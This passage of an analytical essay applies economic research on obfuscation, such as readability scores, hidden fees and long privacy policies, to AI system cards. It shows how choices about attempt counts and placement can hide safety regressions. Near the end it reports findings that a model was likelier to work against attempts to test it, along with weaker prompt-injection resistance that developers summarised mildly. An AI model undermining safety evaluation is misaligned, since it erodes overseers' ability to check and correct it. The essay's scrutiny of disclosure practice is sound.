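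Small differences in language may still matter to investors. Bushee and colleagues separated the complex language in conference calls into an informative part and an obfuscating part, and found that the two parts had opposite relationships with the information gap between investors. In a digest of the study, Arnold (2018) reports that the obfuscating part is associated with a fall of up to 12% in liquidity, or how easily investors can trade the shares.

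### Good products that are hard to evaluate

A seller may also avoid clarity because buyers make mistakes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who chooses how good a product is and how hard it is to evaluate. The buyer then studies the product and may reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a bank that reads a clear system card misjudges the model one time in ten. If the bank would buy the model without reading the card, a developer with a good model gains nothing by writing clearly and has a 10% chance of losing the sale. If the bank would refuse the model without reading the card, a developer with a bad model can sell it only if the bank reads the card and makes a mistake, so that developer has a reason to write simply. These incentives depend on readers making mistakes. If customers could judge the quality of simple products perfectly,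 designers would make only good products and keep them simple.

Complexity and quality can therefore rise together. Asriyan and colleagues find that this happens when the designer's interests move closer to the customer's, because the customer trusts the designer more and checks less. When demand rises or competition weakens, products become more complex and their quality falls. So longer system cards across the industry would not show whether models were getting safer or more dangerous. The effect of competition is less settled than Carlin and Manso's work suggests. Asriyan and colleagues agree with them that competition reduces complexity, but note that most models of obfuscation predict the opposite.

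### What a readability score measures

Much of the evidence on company reports uses readability formulas. The Fog index is

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

On the usual scale, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or more is unreadable.

*Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the stated objectives of two funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Deutsche's statement has 60 words in two sentences, an average of 30 per sentence, and 13 of the words (21.7%) have three or more syllables. Its score on the Gunning Fog index, a measure of reading difficulty, is therefore 0.4 × (30 + 21.7) = 20.7. Schwab's statement is one sentence of 14 words, none with three or more syllables, and scores 5.6.

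The gap reflects a real difference, since part of Deutsche's second sentence explains that "any dividend and interest income is incidental to the pursuit of its objective". But the 13 difficult words include "United" and "expenses", which few investors would find difficult. The score also doesn't measure content. Neither statement mentions the fee, which is the main difference between the two funds.

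The formula can give a better score to a sentence that hides bad news. "The new model helped in 9% of tests, up from 3% for the old model" has fifteen short words and scores 6. "The new model did not help in 91% of tests" has ten and scores 4, which counts as more readable, but it leaves out the safety regression.

*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) makes a similar criticism using annual reports. It shows that common business words such as "company", "operations" and "management" dominate the count of difficult words, and that sentence length is hard to measure accurately in financial documents. Loughran and McDonald recommend using file size instead. Share prices moved more, and analysts disagreed more about future profits, after larger filings. But file size can't separate useful detail from padding either, and Loughran and McDonald don't expect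 it to work well for other types of document, such as press releases.

### Do companies with bad results write worse reports?

In *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (2006), Li scored 55,719 annual reports from American companies. Their average Fog score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials. Companies with lower profits had longer reports and higher scores, a finding Li kept in the version published in 2008. But reports from loss-making companies scored only 0.16 higher than those from profitable ones.

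More importantly, Li found that among profitable companies, profits faded sooner at those with harder-to-read reports. At companies at the 75th percentile of the Fog index, about five cents less of each extra dollar of profit carried over into the next year than at companies at the 25th. The link was stronger where employees held more unexercised stock options. This is some evidence of a motive, because executives with options lose money when the share price falls. However, Li found no sign that harder-to-read reports misled the stock market, so it isn't clear what managers would have gained from them.

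Hard-to-read reports can also have innocent explanations. Large companies, companies with volatile businesses and companies that had recently made acquisitions all wrote harder reports. *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures* (Siano and Wysocki, 2019) found another explanation in the numbers that earlier researchers had deleted before scoring the text. Passages with more numbers use simpler words, even in newspaper articles that have little to do with company results. Once Siano and Wysocki accounted for how many numbers appeared in managers' discussions of their results, most of the link between readability and profit disappeared. Managers may still have chosen to give fewer figures in a bad year, but difficult prose may not be the problem.

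Annual reports also grew longer throughout Li's sample. Siano and Wysocki link the growth of company filings partly to new reporting rules, citing research by Cazier and Pfeiffer and by Dyer and colleagues. Loughran and McDonald point to companies that disclose everything they can to avoid lawsuits. Both pressures apply to AI developers and can lengthen disclosures even when no one is trying to hide anything. A researcher looking for strategic complexity should therefore compare documents from the same year, when every developer faced much the same rules.

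### Index funds that hold the same shares

The best way to rule out necessary complexity is to compare nearly identical products. Funds that track the S&P 500 own the same shares and earn almost the same returns before fees, so they should need almost the same explanation. In 2019, Schwab's fund and Deutsche's both earned about 31.5% before fees. Schwab charged $2 a year on a $10,000 investment, while the most expensive version of Deutsche's fund cost $506 in the first year, including one-time charges.

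deHaan and colleagues studied 38 such funds between 1994 and 2017. Funds with higher fees had more complicated fee structures, with more versions of the same fund and more types of charge. They were also more likely to combine several funds in one prospectus (the document that describes a fund to investors) and to fill its summary with sentences copied from later pages.

The total length of a fund's prospectus had no clear relationship with its fees, but expensive funds used more words and longer sentences in the summary's section on costs. A researcher who measured only whole documents would have missed this. The same problem could arise with a system card if a developer wrote two hundred clear pages and one confusing paragraph about biology.

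On average, even the cheapest version of a high-fee fund cost 0.39 percentage points a year more than the most expensive version of a low-fee fund. This weakens any argument that the complicated fees let each investor choose the cheapest option. The high-fee funds also had longer descriptions of the ordinary risk that share prices fall, even though that risk is the same for all the funds.

Funds seem to have had some choice about how complex their prospectuses were. After new American rules in 2009 required a plain-English summary, the funds with the most complex prospectuses simplified them more than other funds did. deHaan and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the rules coincided with the financial crisis. Some of the improvement may also be chance, since extreme scores tend to move back towards the average.

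Even this evidence doesn't prove intent. Managers may have copied a profitable style from competitors without knowing why it worked, and deHaan and colleagues can't rule out laziness. Chloe Xie, one of the four researchers, told MIT Sloan that the findings do not "make the very strong causal claim that this was done intentionally."

### Testing system cards for intent

Researchers could already test whether a system card's extra detail helps experts. They could give one group of biosecurity specialists the full biology chapter and another a short version with the result, the method and the previous model's result, then ask both groups the same questions, such as whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one. If the group with the full chapter did no better, the extra material would not be helping the experts it is supposedly for. The study would need only the published cards, some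 willing specialists and an agreed set of correct answers. However, whoever writes the short version may cut a detail that matters for a question the study doesn't include.

A second approach is to compare disclosures about similar things, as in the index-fund study. AI models differ more than index funds do, but different developers sometimes run the same public test, and researchers can compare how much explanation each one gives. They can also compare sections of a single card. If a developer puts the old and new models' results side by side for coding, where the new one improved, but a hundred pages apart for biology, the difficulty of the subject doesn't explain the difference well. Researchers need only the current card and its predecessor to check this, provided that the developer published both models' results.

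It is harder to test whether complexity rises with bad news across the industry. If system cards varied as much as the annual reports in Li's sample, researchers would need about 1,200 cards with good news and 1,200 with bad news to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.16 in the Fog index. Far fewer cards exist. Treating each test result as a separate case would enlarge the sample, though results from the same card are not independent. Researchers should also allow for a U-shaped relationship, because a straight-line comparison could miss obfuscation of the worst results if developers also described their best results in great detail.

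Bad results may need more explanation too. When an outside evaluator has reported on the same test, its report can serve as a benchmark for how much explanation the result needs, as analysts' questions do in the financial research. If the evaluator explains the result in a paragraph and the developer takes ten pages, the subject probably didn't require ten pages. Researchers can make this comparison only where outside reports are public, and they can't include bad results that nobody has published.

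The most direct evidence of intent would be a developer keeping a complex form when a simpler one has no drawbacks. In the biology example, the developer would only have to add "up from 3%" after the new result. A journalist or regulator could ask it to do so and publish its answer. A refusal would suggest intent but not prove it, because the developer might fear that a plain statement would expose it to lawsuits or help someone misuse the model.

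Internal documents could settle more cases. If the developer's staff gave executives a one-line comparison of the two models, but the developer published the figures a hundred pages apart, it could hardly claim it had no simpler way to present them. Outsiders can't normally see such documents, but the auditors that Illinois requires may be able to.

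## Figures that cannot be compared: from prices to model evaluations

A bank choosing between two AI models can read two clear system cards and still not know which model is safer. One developer may report how often an attack on its model succeeds on a single try, while the other reports how often an attacker succeeds within a hundred tries. Shoppers have long had similar trouble comparing prices. Economists have explained why sellers profit from this and have studied whether competition fixes it, with mostly discouraging results.

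### Hidden charges and the guests who avoid them

Printer makers advertise cheap printers and earn their money on ink, which can cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners say they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Gabaix and Laibson asked why no rival wins customers over by advertising cheap ink.

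Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel to explain what they call the "curse of debiasing". Suppose a room costs the hotel $100 to supply. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls or room service when they book, but each ends up paying $20 for such extras, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $80, so the hotel just covers its costs. A rival now offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. A guest who hears the warning can avoid those charges by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, which is $10 worth of inconvenience to her. Her stay at the first hotel then costs her $90, counting the inconvenience, so she keeps going there and the rival gains no guests by warning her.

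In their full model, some customers think about the extras from the start. Hotels hide the price of extras when the share of customers who don't think about them is greater than

cost of avoiding the extras ÷ highest price a hotel can charge for them,

which is 10/20, or half, in this example. If 60% of guests are unaware, competition sets the room price at 100 − 0.6 × 20 = $88. Unaware guests pay $108 in total, and the others pay $98, counting their inconvenience. If only 40% are unaware, hotels publish the price of extras, charge $10 for them and $90 for the room, and every guest pays $100.

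Adding more hotels doesn't help, and neither does free advertising, which the model assumes. Competition only passes the hidden profit on to alert guests as cheaper rooms. People do learn, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer avoidable fees the longer they have held an account. But banks keep gaining new customers and inventing new fees.

Something similar could happen with AI models. A bank that learns of a weakness in a cheap model can build its own filter and keep using the model, so the developer of a safer model may gain little by pointing out the weakness. Banks without the staff to build a filter would remain exposed.

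### What happens when more sellers compete

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models several firms that sell the same product, each choosing a price and how complicated to make it. Complicated prices stop some buyers from finding out which firm is cheapest. A firm with many rivals has little chance of being the cheapest, so it has more to gain from confused buyers, and firms add complexity as competition increases. Carlin's work with Manso suggests the opposite, so theory alone doesn't settle whether competition makes prices more or less complicated.

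Beckett (2024), in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, tested a market of this kind for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Sellers could make an object for 100 tokens, and buyers received 800 tokens for each one they bought, so only the price mattered to buyers. In the simplest markets, each seller named one price, while in the most complex markets, sellers split the price into as many as 16 parts that buyers had to add up. Average prices paid were more than 70% higher in the most complex markets. Beckett's estimates suggest this happened because when one seller set a low price, the other could earn most by setting a higher, more complicated price that some buyers would choose by mistake.

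Competition only partly helped in a second experiment. Complexity raised the prices people paid by about 69% with two sellers and about 38% with four. However, buyers comparing four offers made mistakes 20.1% of the time, against 9.9% for those comparing two.

Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) argue in *A search cost model of obfuscation* that sellers may obfuscate even when buyers make no mistakes. In their model, each shop chooses a price and how long a customer must spend learning it. Customers don't know how long this will take until they arrive, and each extra minute of shopping bothers them more than the one before. A shop that wastes ten minutes of a customer's time therefore makes her less willing to visit the next shop, so it can charge her slightly more. All the shops have the same incentive, so the highest price in the market rises until it reaches what a monopolist would charge.

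If shops can waste customers' time at no expense to themselves, technology that makes searching easier does not affect prices, because the shops waste more time to offset it. A true monopolist would have no reason to do this, since its customers have nowhere else to go. Ellison and Wolitzky therefore describe obfuscation as "a consequence of competition".

A compliance officer who has spent a week on one developer's system card may likewise have no patience left for a rival's. Unlike the customers in this model, she can see how long a card is before she opens it, but that may not protect her. Ellison and Wolitzky describe a model by Wilson in which buyers know which of two shops will waste their time and visit the other first. The time-wasting shop can still gain, because the other shop is more certain of getting these customers and raises its prices.

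### Computer memory for a dollar

The internet should have made prices easy to compare. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied Pricewatch, a website that ranked small computer-parts shops by price. From May 2000 to May 2001, they recorded hourly the lowest prices for four types of memory module. They matched these with sales and cost records from a retailer that ran two of the shops.

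Customers were extremely sensitive to price. For one common type of module, the retailer lost about 25% of its sales of the cheapest version for every 1% it added to the price. Falling from first to seventh on the list cut those sales by 83%. A standard rule for pricing a single product predicts a margin of about 3% to 6% of the sale price when customers are this sensitive, but the retailer earned about 12%.

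The retailer made almost nothing on its cheapest modules and between 16% and 27% on the better ones. Shops in this market attracted people with a poor product at a very low price, often with no warranty and a 20% charge for returns, then showed them a page of upgrades. Ellison and Ellison found signs that customers were missing better offers elsewhere. They also found that margins would be higher even if customers knew every price, because price cuts mostly attract people who won't pay for upgrades, which gives shops less reason to cut prices. Confusing customers therefore accounts for only part of the extra margin, and Ellison and Ellison couldn't determine exactly how much.

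Pricewatch changed its rules in response, and the shops adapted each time. When it ranked them by the price of the item alone, some listed a module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then required every shop to offer standard ground shipping for no more than $11. One shop then warned that standard orders had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch eventually ranked shops by price including shipping, which seemed to work, but only for customers happy with the slowest delivery.

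A shop could hardly refuse to take part, because if it advertised a decent module on fair terms, Pricewatch listed it below dozens of cheaper offers. An AI developer that reports its results cautiously could likewise end up lower on a public ranking of models.

### Investments sold on their best case

European banks sell households investments that pay according to a formula, usually linked to a share index. Crédit Agricole's Fixeo, from 2010, ended after 18 months and paid back 112% of the investment if the index was at or above its starting level. Otherwise it continued for another 18 months. It then paid 124% if the index was back at its starting level and 100% if the index was down by no more than 40%. If the index had fallen further, the investor bore the whole fall. The "headline rate", the yearly return in the best case, was 8%.

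Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, used software to read the formulas of 53,541 such products that banks in 16 countries issued between 2002 and 2010. They counted the features in each formula and the different outcomes it allowed. Complexity rose by more than 15% over the period, and products with higher headline rates were more complex.

The average headline rate was 8.2%, while investors actually received an average return of 2% a year. These averages come from different sets of products, and the financial crisis fell in the middle of the period, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far headline rates misled people. The hidden charge is better evidence. For 141 products linked to the same index, Célérier and Vallée calculated what it cost the bank to provide the promised payments. Banks charged investors an average of 0.76% a year more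 than this, on top of the fees they disclosed, and the excess was larger for complex products. Vokata (2022) studied 28,000 products of another kind, which offer a high yield in exchange for more risk, and found much higher built-in fees, averaging 5% to 7% a year, and negative average returns.

*Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), the version Célérier and Vallée published a year later, concludes that complexity is "a by-product" of giving investors the high returns they look for. When interest rates are low, a bank can offer 8% only by attaching conditions, which make the formula long. Buyers who compare headline rates can therefore lead banks to design complex products, even if no banker sets out to confuse them.

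Disclosure rules may have contributed. From 2007, European law required sellers to disclose their commissions and management fees. Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have given banks a stronger reason to build their profit into the formula, where they didn't have to disclose it.

### Two true figures for one model

A test score can also describe a best case, because the developer decides how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a programming task on 30% of its attempts. If the developer gives it five attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the score rises to 83%, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

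The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a particular attack gets past a model's safeguards on 2% of attempts. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts fails every time with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and so succeeds at least once with a probability of 87%. For a success rate of p per attempt and k attempts, the general formula is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 10 | In 100 |
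|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 87% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A developer that wants its model to look both capable and safe can publish success rates of 83% for programming and 2% for attacks, with the number of attempts for each in a footnote. It could also truthfully publish 30% for programming and 87% for attacks for the same model, but that would probably reduce sales.

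Comparisons between developers can be badly misleading. Suppose one developer reports that 2% of attack attempts succeed, and its rival reports a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. The rival's model looks about twenty times worse, but only 0.5% of individual attempts on it succeed, a quarter of the first developer's rate.

A reader who knows the number of attempts still can't always convert one figure into the other, because the formula holds only if every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it also scores 30% on the best of five. An average of 30% per attempt is therefore compatible with any best-of-five score from 30% to 83%, and only the developer has the results for each task.

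Besides the number of attempts, developers choose which test to use, whether the model can use tools such as a web browser, how much computing power it can use on each answer, and which baseline to compare its score with. A score of 60% may look modest compared with last year's model but alarming compared with human experts who score 40%.

By March 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had noticed that developers' documents were hard to compare. Its *AI System Disclosures* (2024) gives the example of Meta, which listed the sources of its first LLaMA model's training data with percentages but mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data for the next version. According to NTIA, such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

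### Three model reports from 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover what danger the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, how the model scored, what they compared the score with, and how they interpreted the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

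*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one researcher did the initial grading of the Gemini report. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing.

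Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so Reed and colleagues counted 23 in their totals. Of these, 16 were partly or fully satisfied for at least one test in the reports, and eight were fully satisfied for at least one, but no single test came close to satisfying all 16, even partly.

| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied | A useful detail it gave | A detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
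| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | Why OpenAI changed a test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open answers | Margins of error on a virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human experts' scores on the virology test | An example question from a private test of bioweapons knowledge |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Margins of error on the virology test | Human experts' scores |

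Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues looked up experts' scores on the same six tests and found that the model outscored the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

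None of the reports included an example question, full details of how the testers had elicited the model's best performance, or a clear account of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. To compare scores in the way the attempts example requires, a reader would need the testing details, including the instructions, the tools, how testers sampled answers and how much computing the model could use.

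Developers may have had decent reasons for leaving out example questions and testing details. A detailed account of the tests could help an attacker or a competitor, and published questions can end up in later models' training data, which spoils the test. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer could publish one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, and could show the full method to an outside party who would vouch for it. These suggestions seem reasonable, and they weaken the case for omitting example questions more than the case for omitting testing details.

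The grades describe three reports from the spring of 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. The standard came out after the reports, so the developers could not have followed it. All three graders had helped to write the standard, so they were measuring the reports against their own idea of good practice. But the reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published too little about these tests to grade, or had published no report.

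### Why test scores are harder to compare than prices

When a hotel splits its price into $80 and $20, a guest can add the two. Lenders can likewise combine interest and many fees into an annual percentage rate, because all of them are measured in money. Test scores have no common unit, so if a model helps with 9% of dangerous biology requests and resists 98% of attacks, the two figures can't simply be added. Anyone who combines them has to decide how much each danger matters.

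Some choices that look like tricks are honest scientific judgements. Counting the best of five attempts makes sense for programming, where software can often check which attempt works, but little sense for medical advice, where a patient can't tell which of five answers is right. For attacks, 100 attempts is a fair test if criminals can automate them, while a lower number may be fairer if the developer closes an account after a few suspicious requests. A law that fixed one number of attempts for every test would misrepresent some risks.

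Comparing scores can even make the more careful developer look worse. Testers of dangerous abilities are supposed to push the model as hard as they can, because a half-hearted test understates the danger. A developer that spends months on this will tend to report higher, more worrying scores than one that spends a weekend. Unless both describe their methods, a bank or a journalist will conclude that the careful developer has the more dangerous model.

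A bank deciding whether to accept an upgrade has an easier comparison to make, between two models from the same developer. The developer can give both the same test with the same settings, and if it has changed the settings since the last release, it can usually test the old model again. Even then, the choice of setting can hide a difference. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, in a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version, with slightly different questions, in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder version, so it probably chose the easier one in good faith. But anyone relying on the report would have thought that the new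 model was no better at virology than the old one.

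## Long documents and where the bad news sits in them

A reader can discover that a developer chose an easy version of a test only if she reaches the page that describes it. Some system cards now have more than 200 pages, and one has 319. There is little research on how people read system cards, but researchers have studied privacy policies, in which websites explain what they do with visitors' data, since the late 1990s. The comparison is limited because people encounter privacy policies while trying to do something else, and even a long policy is much shorter than a system card.

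### The time it takes to read privacy policies

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. In their sample of 75 popular websites, policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes about ten minutes to read.

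The estimate of the number of websites started from figures for March 2008, when the average user visited about 59 sites at work and 112 at home. Multiplying these by twelve, then subtracting about a third of the work sites and a quarter of the home sites to account for repeat visits, left 1,462 sites a year. That meant 244 hours of reading a year, or 40 minutes a day. At the time, people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

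The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody had annual figures, so McDonald and Cranor inferred repeat visits by comparing weekly and monthly figures. They also assumed that people would read every policy, although someone who worries only about credit-card theft could skip most of them. But people who wanted to compare several shops before choosing one might need twice as long.

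Understanding a policy takes longer than reading it. In an online test, McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies and asked five multiple-choice questions about it. With policies of about 2,500 words, the typical person took 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice the ten minutes the estimate allows for reading. Just finding the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines, took about six minutes.

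### Longer policies after a stricter law

Privacy policies have grown longer since then. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected more than a million policies from archived websites and found that the median length rose from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. Isabel Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, studied mostly popular websites, which tend to have longer policies, and found that the average length had quadrupled since 2000. Both studies found a sharper rise around 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and Wagner found another after California's privacy law of 2020.

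The GDPR requires companies to explain their use of personal data concisely and in plain language, but it also requires them to disclose more, and the second requirement seems to have had the stronger effect. Amos and colleagues report that in the first half of 2018, privacy policies that used GDPR-related phrases grew by an average of 136 lines, compared with 15 for other policies. Policies also became harder to read, with the median policy requiring just under twelve years of schooling in 2000 and just over thirteen in 2019.

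Some of the extra text was useful. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) compares 6,278 English-language policies from before and after the GDPR and finds that the later versions covered more of the topics in the law, though often without the detail it requires.

But websites still left a lot out. An earlier study had found web beacons, tiny hidden images that track visitors, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites. In 2019, only 25.8% of the policies in Amos and colleagues' wider sample mentioned beacons. Some of the missing disclosures may have been in other companies' policies, which a fifth of the websites linked to.

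### A first-born child and a kidney

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people notice what they agree to. They invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy took about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students accepted it without opening it, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it.

The students all had to open NameDrop's terms of service, which would have taken about sixteen minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Only 7% of the students declined the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

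The result was much the same with 500 people aged 50 or over. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 83.4% accepted terms under which they owed NameDrop a kidney or another "redundant organ".

The reading times suggest that moderately shortening a document would do little for a casual reader. In 14 seconds, someone reading at 250 words a minute gets through about 58 words, so the first few lines matter much more to her than whether another 2,000 or 4,700 words follow. The participants had less reason to read than a compliance officer at a bank would. Joining a free social network is a small decision, and they thought they were helping to evaluate a new site and could delete their accounts afterwards.

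People may read a larger share of very short documents. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment by Steinfeld in which people who saw a 451-word policy directly on their screens spent close to a minute on it, about half the time they needed to read it all. The NameDrop students spent a far smaller share of the time they needed on the terms of service.

### System cards from six pages to 319

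The first model cards were about a page long. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. The software developer Simon Willison noted in his blog post *System Card* that Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times as long as its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

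| Model | Date | Length of card or report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 60 pages |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 6 pages of assessment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card (Google) | April 2025 | 6 pages |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No safety report |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 120 pages |
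| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 244 pages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 319 pages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Later in 2026 | More than 200 pages |

Disclosures have varied in length as much between companies as over time. In the spring of 2025, one company published 120 pages about its new model, another published six, and a third published none.

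The longest card in the table is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to a small group of partners. The list of contents takes up seven pages. The card has 119 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 56 on capabilities, 34 on the model's own possible welfare, and about three on how the model responds to people who talk about suicide or self-harm.

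The text has about 580,000 characters, or roughly 90,000 words (280 a page) at 6.5 characters a word, counting spaces. Reading it takes six hours at 250 words a minute. Adults usually read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to a review that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, so the reading time ranges from five to almost nine hours. These estimates exclude time to study the charts. A bank officer who wanted to know what had changed since the last model would also need the previous card.

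Few people would read a long disclosure from beginning to end. Readers who know what they are looking for can search for "self-harm" and find the right chapter in seconds, much faster than the participants in McDonald and Cranor's study could find answers. But searching only helps readers who already have a question, and no search term will bring up whatever got worse.

### Can length overwhelm a regulator?

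The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that the volume of material can overwhelm even officials whose job is to read it. Her main example is the American rulemaking process for pollution and toxic chemicals. The agency must consider everything that interested parties send, and nothing requires them to keep it short. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can keep sending comments, memoranda and petitions until groups with small budgets drop out and the agency hears mostly from industry.

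Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture" and blames it on "filter failure", meaning that the law never makes the parties who submit information sort it for the people who have to use it. It can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it. It can also happen when nobody is trying to overwhelm them, because each party has its own reasons to put everything on the record.

Her argument applies only partly to AI. California's officials have no duty to consider every page of a system card, so a developer cannot take up their time by writing a long one. The European AI Office does receive full reports, but it could manage to read them. About eighteen models were above the European threshold in May 2026. One official could read a 319-page report on each in 108 hours, or less than three working weeks, though checking the claims would take far longer.

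The risk is greater for the outside specialists and journalists that California relies on. A two-person research group that spends a day on each card has less time to test the models. If such groups give up, as the public-interest groups in Wendy Wagner's account do, the regulator loses the people who would have told it where to look.

### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card

In June 2026, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how openly each company reported its results and how far outsiders could verify them, but did not test the models. Simula summarizes the work in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). CAISS is its Centre for AI Security and Safety.

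The researchers' most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported several safety regressions with little emphasis, under a reassuring headline. They consider this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The card opens with an executive summary of about 800 words, and many readers probably read no further. The table compares that summary with the regressions Simula lists.

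| Regression, according to Simula | What Anthropic wrote in the executive summary | Page where the relevant section starts |
|---|---|---|
| In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research | Nothing about these tests; alignment is "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview | 129 |
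| The model and its safeguards are worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack the model | Performance is "broadly" comparable to that of the two previous models, with the best result yet on one outside benchmark | 90 |
| The model handles self-harm less well | "Some regressions", after a statement that performance is similar overall | 77 |

The criticism is strongest for the British tests. Simula uses "compromising safety research" to mean that the model works against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour, which is about as serious a finding as a safety test can produce. Someone who read only the executive summary would not know that a government institute had found this. She would learn that the model was slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, which is also a regression, but "slightly" gives a very different impression from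 "seven times".

Both descriptions could be accurate, because Anthropic's summary covers a wide range of behaviour and the sevenfold increase concerns one kind of task. The increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is sevenfold, and so is one from 10% to 70%. Simula's summary gives only the ratio, so its readers also have to go to page 129 to judge how worrying the result is.

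Anthropic chose its emphasis carefully when it reported results on prompt injection. In the executive summary, it wrote that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. Mythos 5 therefore did worse than one of the earlier models, but the summary does not identify which. A company already using the safer of the two would have to read the chapter to learn that switching to Mythos 5 would be a regression.

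The self-harm result is harder to call hidden, because Anthropic used the word "regressions" on the first page of the summary. Anthropic added that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot, had largely dealt with the problem. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model. A hospital that builds a service on the model writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume it gets the same protection. The state laws' ban on misleading statements would not help the hospital either, because the ban does not cover self-harm.

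Most people never open the card. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that the level of misaligned behaviour "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and referred readers to the card for the full assessment. The paragraph does not mention that the model did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The account of the model's alignment becomes milder from the chapter to the executive summary and again in the announcement, while the number of readers presumably grows.

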